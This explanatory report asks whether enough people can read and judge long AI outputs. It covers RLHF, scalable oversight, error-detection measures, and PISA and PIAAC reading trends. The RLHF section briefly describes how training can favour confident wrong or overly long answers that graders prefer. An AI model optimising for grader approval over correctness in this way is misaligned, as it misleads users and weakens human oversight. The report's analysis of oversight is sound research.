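# Will there be enough people able to read and judge long AI outputs?

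## What does it take to check a long AI output?

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write book-length reports, large computer programs and mathematical proofs faster than anyone can read them. Before people act on such output, a person, here called a checker, usually has to judge whether it is correct and fit for use. Some checkers are specialists whom AI companies pay to grade their models. Others are lawyers, engineers or officials who must approve a draft.

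Over the same years, reading tests in many countries have shown a decline in sustained reading, the ability to follow a long text closely enough to connect, compare and evaluate its parts. Together, the two trends raise the question of whether there will be enough people able to check long AI outputs. The answer depends a good deal on what checkers do and at what stage of an AI system's development or use they do it.

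### Where human judgement enters

Human judgement first matters in training. A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model that was asked to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then ran on into scraps of law and calendar trivia. Developers turn such a model into a usable assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training it to produce outputs that people's judgements, or a model of those judgements, rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this:

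1. Forty contractors, chosen through a screening test, wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different outputs that models had written for the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which output people would prefer. It expresses its prediction as a single number.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

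The contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

Nobody has to read anything in the third step. The contractors' judgements, including their mistakes, reach the language model only through the reward model. If the contractors tend to prefer confident wrong answers, training will favour such answers. Lambert points out that a preferred answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. He also lists known biases in such comparisons, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. Both seem likely to do more damage when the answers are long. The method relies on it being easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and it is not obvious how far that holds when each answer is as long as a book.

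RLHF is now only one part of training. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and they use AI feedback in place of some human comparisons. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, so it is hard to say how many human graders developers still need.

Developers also need human judgement when they test a model before release. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rate answers to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. Later tests need more specialised people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results blind, and even they agreed with one another only to a limited extent. Expert evaluators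 are checkers like these, who have specialist knowledge and are paid by a developer for their judgement.

People also review finished AI outputs in their everyday work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. If the radiologist misses an error, it goes into the patient's file. In training, a grader's careless comparison is one among tens of thousands, and random mistakes partly cancel out, though blind spots that all the graders share do not.

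Researchers have long expected human judgement to fall short at some point, and they use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge well unaided. Definitions of the problem differ. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace one to a 2016 paper, which defined it as making good use of limited human supervision. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A common approach is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, have people make those, and combine the results. Other approaches have AI systems debate each other or criticise each other's work in front of a human judge. *Automated alignment is harder than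 you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise and have no crisp answer. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to cause trouble long before AI writes things that experts cannot understand.

### What a checker does

Suppose an official receives a 50,000-word AI-written report on flood defences for a coastal town. Chapter 2 puts the cost of a sea wall at £40 million, but Chapter 9 uses £31 million to rank the options. A survey cited for local water levels covers a different river, and the report never mentions that the wall would push floodwater towards the next town along the coast.

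To catch all this, the official has to read the whole text and keep track of its main claims, from memory or in good notes. The official can find the problem with the two cost figures only by comparing them, and the problem with the survey only by opening it. The missing neighbour is harder to catch, because the omission doesn't make any sentence in the report wrong, so the official has to think of what should be there. The official then has to decide whether to accept the report, correct it, send it back or reject it, which means judging how much each fault matters. A wrong cost, unlike a wrong page number, might change the recommendation.

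Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring part of such work into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The official has the information about the sea wall's cost from the start but may not notice it, because the two figures are a hundred pages apart.

This kind of checking takes sustained reading, subject knowledge, time and motivation. A checker needs sustained reading to connect the two cost figures and subject knowledge to think of the neighbouring town. A capable person can still lack time or motivation. Gaube and colleagues list knowledge, skills, motivation and available time among the conditions for effective oversight. Bowman and colleagues assume that their ideal evaluators have the necessary skills or knowledge and make a good-faith effort.

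Checking a long AI output takes reading skill, subject knowledge, time and motivation, and a shortage of each calls for a different remedy. A hydrologist who has only twenty minutes for a report needs more time rather than a reading course, while a patient reader with a free afternoon may still not know enough hydrology to judge it. Motivation depends heavily on the workplace, and Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Motivation can also increase. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions put more effort into verification and deferred less to automation.

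### How long the reading takes

Time is the easiest of the four to estimate. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the flood report takes about 3.5 hours to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most would need between about 2 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours 45 minutes.

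These figures are probably too low for checking. The studies measured reading for comprehension or pleasure, and Brysbaert excluded proofreading and studying for facts. Most participants were also university students, who in one study averaged 248 words a minute, compared with 218 for people from outside the university.

An old type of reading test is closer to what a checker does. Each short paragraph has a word near the end that does not fit, and the reader has to mark it. On one version with easy paragraphs, students read about 309 words a minute. On a version with harder paragraphs, Brysbaert reports that two groups of students averaged 154 and 130. At the two slower speeds, the flood report would take between 5 and 6.5 hours. Applying speeds from a six-minute test to a whole report gives only a rough estimate, but the results suggest that looking for errors in difficult prose is slower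 than reading it.

None of this includes opening a source. If the report has 200 references and the official spends five minutes on each, checking them adds almost 17 hours. Most people would check only a sample, and the result would depend on which references they picked.

People under time pressure have to skip parts of a long text. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The questions were meant for fluent, college-educated adults. Without AI help, four of the five participants averaged 49% correct. The fifth scored 89%, and the researchers left that person out of their results. Five people are too few to explain why one scored so much higher than the others.

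### Measuring how well someone checks

A checker's hit rate is the share of real errors they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Either rate alone can be misleading. For example, someone who flags every sentence has a perfect hit rate but doesn't help anyone tell the errors from the sound sentences.

Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), or the sensitivity index:

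d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell-shaped normal curve. For 50%, z is 0; for 5%, it is −1.645; and for 90%, it is about 1.28. A checker who finds half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound work therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. One who finds 90% of the errors with the same false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.93. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell errors from sound work.

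*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a worked example with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The hit rate is the highest so far, but d′ is only 2.00. The table applies all three pairs of rates to an imaginary report with 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors found, out of 20 | Sound claims flagged, out of 980 |
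|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.645 | 10 | 49 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 18 | 49 |
| 93.32% | 30.85% | 2.00 | about 19 | about 302 |

When errors are rare, even a good checker raises more false alarms than real ones, and somebody has to spend time on each.

The measure d′ shows how well a person can tell good from bad, separately from how readily they object. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they become more reluctant to flag items rather than less able to spot faults. Managers who mistook this for lost ability would choose the wrong remedy. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same approach to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

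The measure is independent of a person's readiness to object only if their impressions of sound items and of faulty items both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful for some tasks. The measure also requires a list of items, each either sound or faulty. Claims and citations fit that requirement well enough, but the town missing from the flood report fits only if the person designing the test decides beforehand to count its absence as an error.

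### The worry in five links

The argument that the world is heading for a shortage of checkers has five links:

1. Sustained reading is declining.
2. The decline reaches the people who are likely to become checkers.
3. Checking depends on sustained reading, so that weaker readers miss more errors or need more time to find them.
4. The volume of AI work that needs checking grows faster than the capacity to check it.
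5. Nothing adequate replaces human reading, whether AI assistance, automatic tests or computer-checked proofs.

Each link needs its own evidence. National averages are relevant to the first link but much less relevant to the second, because checkers are a small and mostly well-educated group. The average can fall even if the strongest readers don't get worse.

If AI output outgrows people's capacity to check it and nothing adequate replaces human readers, there will be too few checkers even if nobody's reading gets worse. A decline in reading would worsen that shortage only if it affected likely checkers and a skill their work depends on.

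## Are young people getting worse at reading long texts?

The main evidence for a decline in sustained reading comes from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000 and published the 2025 results in September 2026. Reading scores fell more from the previous round than they had between any two earlier rounds, and since 2018 students' success rate has fallen fastest on questions about longer texts. It is less clear whether teenagers' attention spans have shrunk, and even less clear what the results mean for the few who will check complicated work for a living.

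### How the test works

More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in PISA in 2025. Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*, compared the method to an opinion poll, since the OECD tests a sample in each country and the samples together represent about 33 million 15-year-olds. The test lasts two hours, and most countries give it on computers. Science was the main subject in 2025, but the test also covered reading and mathematics. Students do not revise for the test, and Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, says the results do not affect their grades.

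Every round of PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds. *PISA y la lectura de textos largos* (Fernández, 2026) points out that a falling score therefore means that one group did worse than an earlier one did at the same age, not that individual students became worse readers.

Scores have no natural unit, so in 2000 the OECD set the reading scale to give its members an average of 500, with about two-thirds of students scoring between 400 and 600. It also divides the scale into levels. It considers Level 2 the minimum every student should reach and counts students at Levels 5 and 6 as top performers.

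### How far scores have fallen

In 2025 the average reading score across OECD countries was 461, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Across the 35 member countries with comparable results, the average had fallen about 14 points since 2022. The OECD puts the fall since 2015 at 28 points, compared with 16 points among the other participants.

Published averages differ because they include different countries, but all show a decline. Schleicher gives 463 for only those 35 countries. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Internazionale, 2026), a Reuters story, gives a peak of 501 in 2012 and a score of 466 in 2025, probably for the smaller set of countries that the OECD uses for its longest trends.

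The OECD estimates that students around the age of 15 gain about 20 points in a year of schooling. At that rate, the fall since 2015 equals nearly a year and a half of schooling. This conversion is rough, because the OECD's estimates of the yearly gain in reading range from about 11 points in Serbia to about 34 in Scotland. The estimate for the United States is 12. At that rate, the American fall of 14 points since 2022 equals more than a year of school, but at 20 points a year it equals eight months. The OECD advises against converting every difference into years.

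If scores follow a bell curve with the spread the OECD originally set, today's average student, who scores 28 points below the 2015 average, would have done better than about 39% of students that year, instead of 50%. That is a large shift for a whole population in ten years, but a great many 15-year-olds still read as well as their predecessors did.

### Longer texts and hasty answers

For people checking AI outputs, the kind of question students got wrong matters more than the average score. The OECD found that success rates fell fastest on tasks with longer texts. Between 2018 and 2022, they also fell sharply on tasks that required students to evaluate what they had read, or to remember and combine several pieces of information, sometimes from more than one source. They fell least on tasks that required a single piece of information, since a student can often find it without reading everything.

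This is like the difference between looking up the cost of the sea wall in the imaginary flood report and noticing that two chapters give different costs. K-12 Dive reports that the OECD's Schleicher thinks students have slipped most on the kinds of reading that AI makes especially valuable. But the OECD's own chapter found that over the whole period from 2018 to 2025, the decline was more even across types of task, while text length remained a strong influence. The evidence about length is therefore firmer than the evidence that students are losing the critical thinking a checker needs.

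Even the long texts in PISA are far shorter than the 50,000-word reports a checker might have to read, because students have to read several texts and answer questions about them within an hour. If students already struggle more with the longer PISA texts, they probably struggle even more with book-length reports, but PISA does not measure that.

The OECD also reports a rise in what it calls hasty reading, which means answering quickly and wrongly. Its figures for this need some sorting out:

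- The clearest figure comes from the start of the reading test, where students respond to simple written statements and the OECD records their speed and accuracy. Between 2018 and 2025 the share of hasty readers on these items rose from almost 7% to 11%. Education News' *Global reading decline raises warning for Kenya* gives the decimals as 6.6% and 11.4%. The share of accurate and fluent readers fell by about seven percentage points.
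- The web page for the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* puts the increase differently: "instances" of hasty reading nearly doubled to 9%. The page does not define an instance. The word suggests a share of answers rather than of students, and the OECD does report that hasty answers became more common in the rest of the reading test, but the link between that finding and the 9% is a guess.

Either way, about nine in ten students are not hasty readers. The opening items are also too simple to measure sustained reading. A student who gets them wrong may be rushing, may read poorly or may not care about the test.

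### Have attention spans shrunk?

In the OECD's *Foreword* to the results, Schleicher writes of "a world of shrinking attention spans". Scores fell throughout the reading test, but they fell more in the later sections than in the early ones, as one would expect if students now lose concentration sooner.

In an annex to the results, the OECD looked for the same pattern elsewhere and mostly did not find it. It first compared students who took reading in the first hour with students who took it in the second. Students are assigned an order at random, so the two groups should contain equally good readers. On average across 35 OECD countries, students scored more than 10 points lower in the second hour. That looks like tiredness, although the subject they had just finished may also play a part. If students' stamina had declined since 2018, this gap should have grown, but it does not seem to have.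 In most cases, reading scores fell more among students who took reading first, when they were fresh. Only Belgium, Kosovo and Lithuania stood out for the opposite pattern.

The second check used the science test. A quarter of the students who took it got a version with three blocks of about 11 to 13 questions each. The OECD rotated the order of the blocks, so the same questions came early for some students and late for others. In most countries students did slightly worse on questions that came late. The drop exceeded four percentage points in only a few places, such as Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand, and in Korea and Kenya students did better at the end. Countries where students tired more in 2025 had not seen larger declines over the years. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two hours, because it measures tiredness in a single year, and in science rather than reading.

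A third check was for careless answers in the questionnaire that students also fill in. One set of questions contains three statements such as "I make friends easily at school" and three with an opposing meaning, such as "I feel lonely at school". A student who gives the same response to all six is probably not paying attention. Across 23 OECD countries, the share of students who did this was somewhat lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

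Given these checks, the decline is more likely to come from more students reading carelessly from the start than from students losing concentration partway through. Hasty answers are more common even on the first questions, and fewer students now fail to reach the last ones. They seem more inclined to guess and move on. Guessing might also explain some of the steeper fall in the later sections, where a slower student in 2018 might not have answered at all.

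PISA cannot show whether such students are unable to read carefully or just don't bother to. The distinction matters for the supply of checkers, because a workplace can do something about motivation. In most countries, students said they had put less effort into the test than students in 2022 and 2018 had. If they were telling the truth, some of the fall in scores reflects motivation on the day rather than ability. However, the same students took the reading and science tests, so a general loss of effort should have hurt science scores too, and average science scores did not change significantly between 2022 and 2025. Low effort may do the most harm on long texts, because a student who skims can still answer a short question.

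### Who lost ground

Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from advantaged families and by 4 points among students from disadvantaged ones. Schleicher calls this the biggest surprise in the results. It is also relevant to the argument that there will be a shortage of checkers, which assumes that the decline reaches the people likely to do the checking. Children from well-off homes are more likely to enter the professions, where those people are likely to work.

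Plenty of advantaged students are mediocre readers, though, and the results look different when students are grouped by score instead of family background. The score needed to be in the top tenth of readers fell by 13 points between 2022 and 2025, slightly less than the average score did, and the gap between the top and bottom tenths grew by about 3 points. Strong and weak readers both got worse between 2015 and 2025, but weak readers lost more. The share of students below Level 2 rose by ten percentage points over that decade, while the share at Levels 5 and 6 fell by two.

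A fall of two percentage points is large relative to the share of students who reach those levels, which Fernández puts at 6% across the OECD. If the share was about 8% in 2015, the top group has shrunk by roughly a quarter. Fernández says tasks at these levels may involve long texts, counterintuitive ideas, and telling fact from opinion when the clues about the source are only implicit. These tasks are closer to a checker's work than anything else in PISA, so this decline is probably the most worrying of the results for the future supply of checkers.

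The problem is still easy to overstate. In Spain, only 2% of students reach Levels 5 and 6, and the public broadcaster reported that only 2% could read long and complex texts. Fernández objects that the figure does not mean the other 98% cannot read a long text. Those levels require several demanding skills, and a student can fall short on any of them.

Science results give some reason for optimism, because technical checking draws heavily on top performers in science, and this group does not seem to be shrinking. Their share, about 7%, did not change between 2015 and 2025, and the scores of the best tenth have been stable since PISA began to track science in 2006. Top performers can spot flawed interpretations of data and assess whether a source is credible. Cormann estimates that the 91 participating countries and economies have around 1.9 million such students, although almost half do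 not expect to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at age 30.

### Differences between countries

The OECD average also combines very different national trends. The last column of the table shows each country's average change per ten years, which the OECD calculated by fitting a straight line through the country's results from 2015 to 2025.

| | Reading score, 2025 | Change since 2022 | Trend per decade, 2015–2025 |
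|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 535 | −8 | −3 |
| Japan | 503 | −13 | −7 |
| United Kingdom | 494 | 0 | −7 |
| United States | 490 | −14 | −7 |
| Finland | 474 | −16 | −55 |
| Türkiye | 472 | +16 | +34 |
| Netherlands | 441 | −18 | −62 |
| Latvia | 430 | −45 | −51 |
| Average of 35 OECD countries | 463 | −14 | −27 |

Reading scores in Finland, whose schools foreign educators used to study, have fallen at twice the average rate but are still above the OECD average. Singapore has the highest reading score in the world, and its score has barely changed in a decade, so the declines in Finland and the Netherlands are not an unavoidable consequence of growing up in the 2010s. The figures for the United States and the Netherlands need some caution because those countries did not meet all of PISA's sampling standards.

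Companies can hire people in other countries to check AI outputs, so a fall in one country's reading scores need not leave them short of readers. But PISA is a poor guide to the worldwide supply of readers, because India did not take part in 2025 and the four Chinese jurisdictions that entered together, with an average of 527, have no published trend.

The United States also tests older students through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government runs. NAEP last tested reading in grade 12, at about age 17 or 18, in 2024. The average score was the lowest since the series began in 1992, down 3 points from 2019 and 10 points from 1992. About 32% of students scored below NAEP's Basic level, while 35% reached its Proficient level. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) notes that the 14-point US fall in PISA matched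 the fall across other OECD countries, but that figure can't be compared with NAEP's 3-point drop because the tests use different scales. The NAEP results do suggest that the weakness isn't confined to 15-year-olds who will soon catch up. Like PISA, NAEP has no consequences for the students who take it.

### Why it may be happening

The OECD concluded that changes in the test or in the mix of students could not account for the decline. It offers several explanations, including classroom disruption and changing reading habits, and treats them as complementary.

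The pandemic is a poor explanation for the decline on its own, though it is the most popular one. OECD reading scores peaked around 2012, long before schools closed. The length of closures also does little to predict how far scores fell. Swedish schools stayed open in the spring of 2020, yet Sweden's reading score fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica and Colombia each closed schools for around 20 weeks, but Costa Rica's score did not change significantly, while Colombia's fell by about 9 points. The pandemic may have done lasting damage in other ways, such as by making absence from school more normal. Across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade students who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. Students' use of AI cannot have started the decline, because scores began falling about ten years before ChatGPT appeared.

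Other explanations rest on correlations between countries. Reading scores tended to fall more in countries where students' curiosity declined more (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also fell more where a growing share of students reported threats from other students (−0.63). The second correlation is stronger, yet few people would name threats as the main reason teenagers struggle with long texts. Among dozens of survey questions, some will correlate strongly with reading scores by chance or because something else affects both. The OECD warns against treating any of these links as causes.

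Cormann points to more screen time and less reading for pleasure. The change in reading habits, at least, is well documented. PISA surveys showed that students enjoyed reading less in 2018 than in 2009 and were more likely to read only when they had to. Adults are reading less for pleasure too. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years of the American Time Use Survey* (Jessica Bone and colleagues, 2025) uses a government survey that asks Americans aged 15 and over how they spent the previous day. The share who had read for pleasure, including newspapers and e-books, fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. Those who did read, however, spent slightly longer on it than readers had twenty years earlier. Many casual readers seem to have stopped while a smaller group kept going, and many future checkers may come from that group. The study does not show that people who stop reading for pleasure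 become worse at reading.

In *The Great Reading Recession*, Hendrick (2026) blames teaching more than screens for the decline in reading. In Hendrick's view, schools have treated reading as a set of general skills and neglected the knowledge students need to understand a text. Hendrick notes that Singapore has the world's best reading scores despite some of the heaviest smartphone use, and that England, which adopted a knowledge-rich curriculum and systematic phonics, has avoided the decline seen in Wales and Scotland. The Singapore example is weak evidence, because phones could do harm there that good schools more than make up for. The comparison within Britain is better evidence, but it covers only three school systems.

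The two explanations have different implications for checkers. If the problem is missing background knowledge, specialists reading in their own field should be largely unaffected. If people have lost the habit of reading anything long, even specialists could struggle with a report on their own subject.

### From teenagers to checkers

The decline in teenagers' reading scores does not explain any current shortage of experienced people to check AI outputs. Anyone now aged 30 or over turned 15 by 2011, before OECD reading scores peaked. The professionals who graded OpenAI's GDPval tasks had an average of fourteen years' experience, so nearly all of them must belong to these earlier generations. Nobody who was 15 in 2025 is checking AI outputs professionally today, and most will not turn 30 until about 2039 or 2040. The decline could begin to matter in the 2030s, as the students tested in 2022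 and 2025 enter the professions.

Even then, a PISA average will be a weak guide to how well those professionals check AI outputs. Many people keep improving as readers after 15, and a profession selects its members and trains them for years. PISA texts cover general subjects, whereas an engineer or lawyer reads mainly in a field they know. And a teenager who rushed through a test that didn't count may later read very carefully when a client's money depends on it.

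The results are better evidence about the pool from which professions will recruit. A smaller share of 15-year-olds now reads at the highest levels, so universities and employers will have to compete harder for those students or teach more of the others to read long texts. The remaining strong readers could easily fill the posts if the world needs only a few hundred thousand people to check AI work. But if checking becomes part of most professional jobs, employers will have to rely on many people who were never top performers, and the fall in the average will matter much more.

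## How many adults can read and judge long, dense texts?

About one in eight adults in the countries covered by the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills reads well enough to follow and evaluate long, dense texts, or roughly 80 million people. The survey, usually called PIAAC after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, is the largest skills test of adults. In 2022 and 2023 it tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, who represent a population of 673 million (Schleicher and Scarpetta, 2024, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations*). It is better evidence than PISA about the people who check AI outputs for a living today, because they left school some time ago.

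### What the survey measures

The survey covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving, each on a 500-point scale. Its definition of literacy includes both understanding and evaluating a text, and the latest version put more weight on judging whether information is accurate and relevant. The average literacy score is 260. The OECD divides the scale into six levels, and the top three matter most for checkers. The table draws on the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

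| Level | Score | Share of adults aged 16–65 | What readers at this level can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 276–325 | 30.9% | Compare and evaluate several pieces of information in a dense or lengthy text, including sources that disagree |
| 4 | 326–375 | 10.6% | Read long, dense texts over multiple pages, connect scattered information, and weigh subtle claims about evidence |
| 5 | 376 or more | 1.1% | Probably combine several dense texts and judge whether unfamiliar sources are reliable |

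An official at Level 3 could probably spot two conflicting costs for a sea wall in a short set of documents. One at Level 4 should also be able to account for a condition that changes the answer, such as a cost that holds only if the wall stays below a certain height.

The description of Level 5 includes "probably" because the OECD inferred what these readers can do from the hardest Level 4 tasks. It left very long or complex sets of documents out of the test, partly because they would have taken too much time. Like PISA, PIAAC therefore includes no text as long as a 50,000-word report. A Level 4 score makes it more likely that a person could check such a report, but doesn't show that they could.

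Among adults aged 25 to 64, 42% reach Level 3 or above and 12% reach Level 4 or above, according to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*. Among graduates, including those with qualifications shorter than a bachelor's degree, 60% reach at least Level 3, and in both Finland and Japan over 80% do. But 13% of graduates score at Level 1 or below, where texts are rarely longer than a page.

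Employers who want good readers should be wary of using a degree as a proxy for reading skill. Finns who stopped after upper secondary school average 288 points, which Schleicher and Scarpetta note is over 25 points above the average for graduates in Chile, Israel, Lithuania or Poland.

### Are graduates worse readers than they used to be?

Graduates' average literacy score fell by about 9 points between the first round of PIAAC, held around 2012 in most countries, and the 2023 round. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports significant falls among graduates in 13 of the 27 countries and economies that took part in both rounds. Graduates improved only in Finland.

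A group's average score can fall without anyone reading worse, so this may not show that the decline in reading has reached the people likely to check AI outputs. Suppose five people score 320, 300, 280, 260 and 240, and only the top two have degrees. The graduates average 310 and the others 260. If the person who scores 280 then earns a degree and all five scores stay the same, the graduates' average drops to 300 and the others' to 250.

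The OECD warns about this selection effect, which must explain some of the fall because the share of adults with degrees rose almost everywhere. It rose by more than 14 percentage points in Ireland, Korea and Flanders (the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium).

The growing share of graduates probably doesn't explain all of the fall in their scores. In the example, the average for all five people stays at 280, whereas in PIAAC the average for all adults aged 25 to 64 also fell by about 9 points. New Zealand had one of the five largest falls among graduates even though its share of graduates did not rise. Finland's graduates read better than before even though there were more of them. Ageing and immigration also changed the populations, but when the OECD adjusted for age, sex and immigrant background, the trends in most countries changed only modestly.

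Changes to the test are another possible cause. Only about a third of the 2023 literacy questions had appeared in the first round, and everyone took the 2023 test on a tablet, whereas about a quarter had taken the earlier one on paper. The OECD puts the standard error from linking the two tests at 3.27 points, which gives a margin of about 6 points either way before counting ordinary sampling error. The 9-point fall is probably real, but the true fall could easily be half that size. Nine points is also small compared with the differences between individuals, since the standard deviation for all adults is 55 points.

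Specialist checking depends more on the strongest readers than on the average, and the results for strong readers are fairly good. The OECD attributes most of the decline in average literacy to the weakest readers. The share of adults at Levels 4 and 5 rose in Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Flanders, Germany and Norway. It fell in Korea, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland and Slovakia. In most other places, including the United States and Japan, scores near the top did not change significantly.

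These are shares of the population, and the OECD does not seem to have published a matching count of people. Where the working-age population is shrinking, as in Japan, a stable share means fewer strong readers.

The United States seems to have lost mid-level readers. Peggy Carr, commissioner of the federal education statistics agency, NCES, described a "dwindling middle". The agency's release *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) reports that the share of adults at Level 3 or above fell from 48% in 2017 to 44% in 2023. Over those six years, the working-age population grew by much less than the 9% or so needed to keep the number of such readers steady. Some of the fall may be artificial, because the 2023 figures seem to include people whose English was too weak for the test, whom the earlier survey left out.

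### A rough size for the pool

Taking 12% of 673 million gives about 80 million adults at Level 4 or above. The 12% is for people aged 25 to 64, but the 673 million are aged 16 to 65. The share for the wider age band is 11.7%, which gives a similar total of 79 million.

A bigger worry is that the OECD average counts every country equally, so Estonia affects it as much as the United States does. In the OECD's *Percentage of adults who performed at each proficiency level in literacy*, the share of adults at Level 4 or above ranges from 2% in Chile to 35% in Finland. The two most populous participants, the United States (13.3%) and Japan (23.4%), are both above average. Weighting each country by its approximate working-age population raises the total for participating countries slightly, to perhaps 85 million adults. The world total must be higher, because neither China nor India took part and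 the survey stops at age 65.

Eighty million is the number of strong general readers, and only a fraction of them could check any particular report. The following shares are invented, to show how quickly the pool narrows for something like the flood report:

1. One in 100 of the 80 million knows enough about the subject. That leaves 800,000 people.
2. One in ten of those can spare five hours a week, which leaves 80,000.
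3. Half of those are willing to spend the time checking AI outputs, which leaves 40,000.

Together they would supply 200,000 hours a week. A careful reading of 50,000 words takes 6.5 hours, so they could read about 30,000 reports of that length a week if they opened none of the sources. Whether that is enough depends on how many reports people produce with AI and how many of those need an expert.

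The exercise is more useful for comparing constraints than for its total. If the share of adults at Level 4 or above fell from 12% to 10%, a large drop by PIAAC's standards, the number of checkers would fall by about 17%, from 40,000 to about 33,000. If each checker had two hours a week instead of five, capacity would fall by 60%. Employers can change hours within months, and pay affects how many specialists will do this work for AI developers, but a population's reading ability changes over decades.

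Multiplying the shares also wrongly treats reading ability and subject knowledge as unrelated. Hydrologists are mostly graduates and so read better than the average adult. If one in 100 adults knows the subject, the estimate is therefore too low. Level 4 may also be too high a cutoff, because a hydrologist at Level 3 could well catch more errors in a flood report than a Level 4 reader who has never studied rivers. About 280 million adults in the participating countries read at Level 3 or above.

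### Reading ability after 15

PIAAC results suggest that people's reading ability can still change after 15, which makes the fall in PISA scores less alarming than it would otherwise be. The OECD can compare people born in the same years at two different ages, although the survey does not follow individuals. In nine countries and regions, including Canada, England, Germany and Sweden, those who were 16 to 23 in 2012 had clearly gained literacy by the time they were 27 to 34. In six others, including Korea, Poland and Singapore, people aged 27 to 34 in 2023 read worse than the same generation had in the survey's first round.

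Literacy and numeracy can improve a lot in early adulthood. *A decade later*, from England's National Foundation for Educational Research, compared people aged 16 to 24 in 2012 with the same generation at 25 to 34. The share with high proficiency in both skills rose from 8% to 20%. Migration may account for part of the increase, but this generation clearly had not reached its limit by the end of school. Improvement isn't automatic, though, since young adults in some countries lost ground.

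Reading skill usually declines later in life. According to the OECD, graduates who were 25 to 34 in the first round scored 12 points lower about a decade later, and those who were 45 to 54 scored 20 points lower. Taken at face value, this is a problem for anyone who relies on experienced professionals to check long AI outputs.

But much of the younger group's loss may have little to do with age. Graduates aged 25 to 34 in 2023 scored 8 points lower than graduates of the same age did in the first round. If whatever caused that gap, including any change in the test's difficulty, lowered everyone's scores equally, aging would account for only about 4 of the 12 points lost. The same adjustment would reduce the older group's loss too, but by less.

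In Korea and Poland, literacy among all adults who had reached 55 to 65 by 2023 had fallen by around 40 points since the first round, while in Denmark, Germany and Sweden it had not changed significantly. The OECD takes this difference as a sign that investment in skills can delay the decline. It also fits the idea that people who keep reading demanding texts at work stay better at reading them, but a comparison between countries can't establish that.

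### What happens when students read hard texts

PIAAC scores give little information about how a person misreads a difficult text. A few researchers have studied this directly by watching or testing university students. The best-known study, *They Don't Read Very Well*, involved 85 English majors at two regional universities in Kansas. Each student had 20 minutes with a researcher to read aloud from the first seven paragraphs of Charles Dickens's novel *Bleak House* and put them into plain English, a sentence or two at a time. Students could look up words on their phones.

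Wexler reports in *Struggles with 'Bleak House'* that only four of the 85 students reached a detailed, literal understanding of the passage. Another 38% were "competent" but understood only about half of it, and 58% quickly became lost. One student thought a lawyer's "great whiskers" meant there was a cat in the room.

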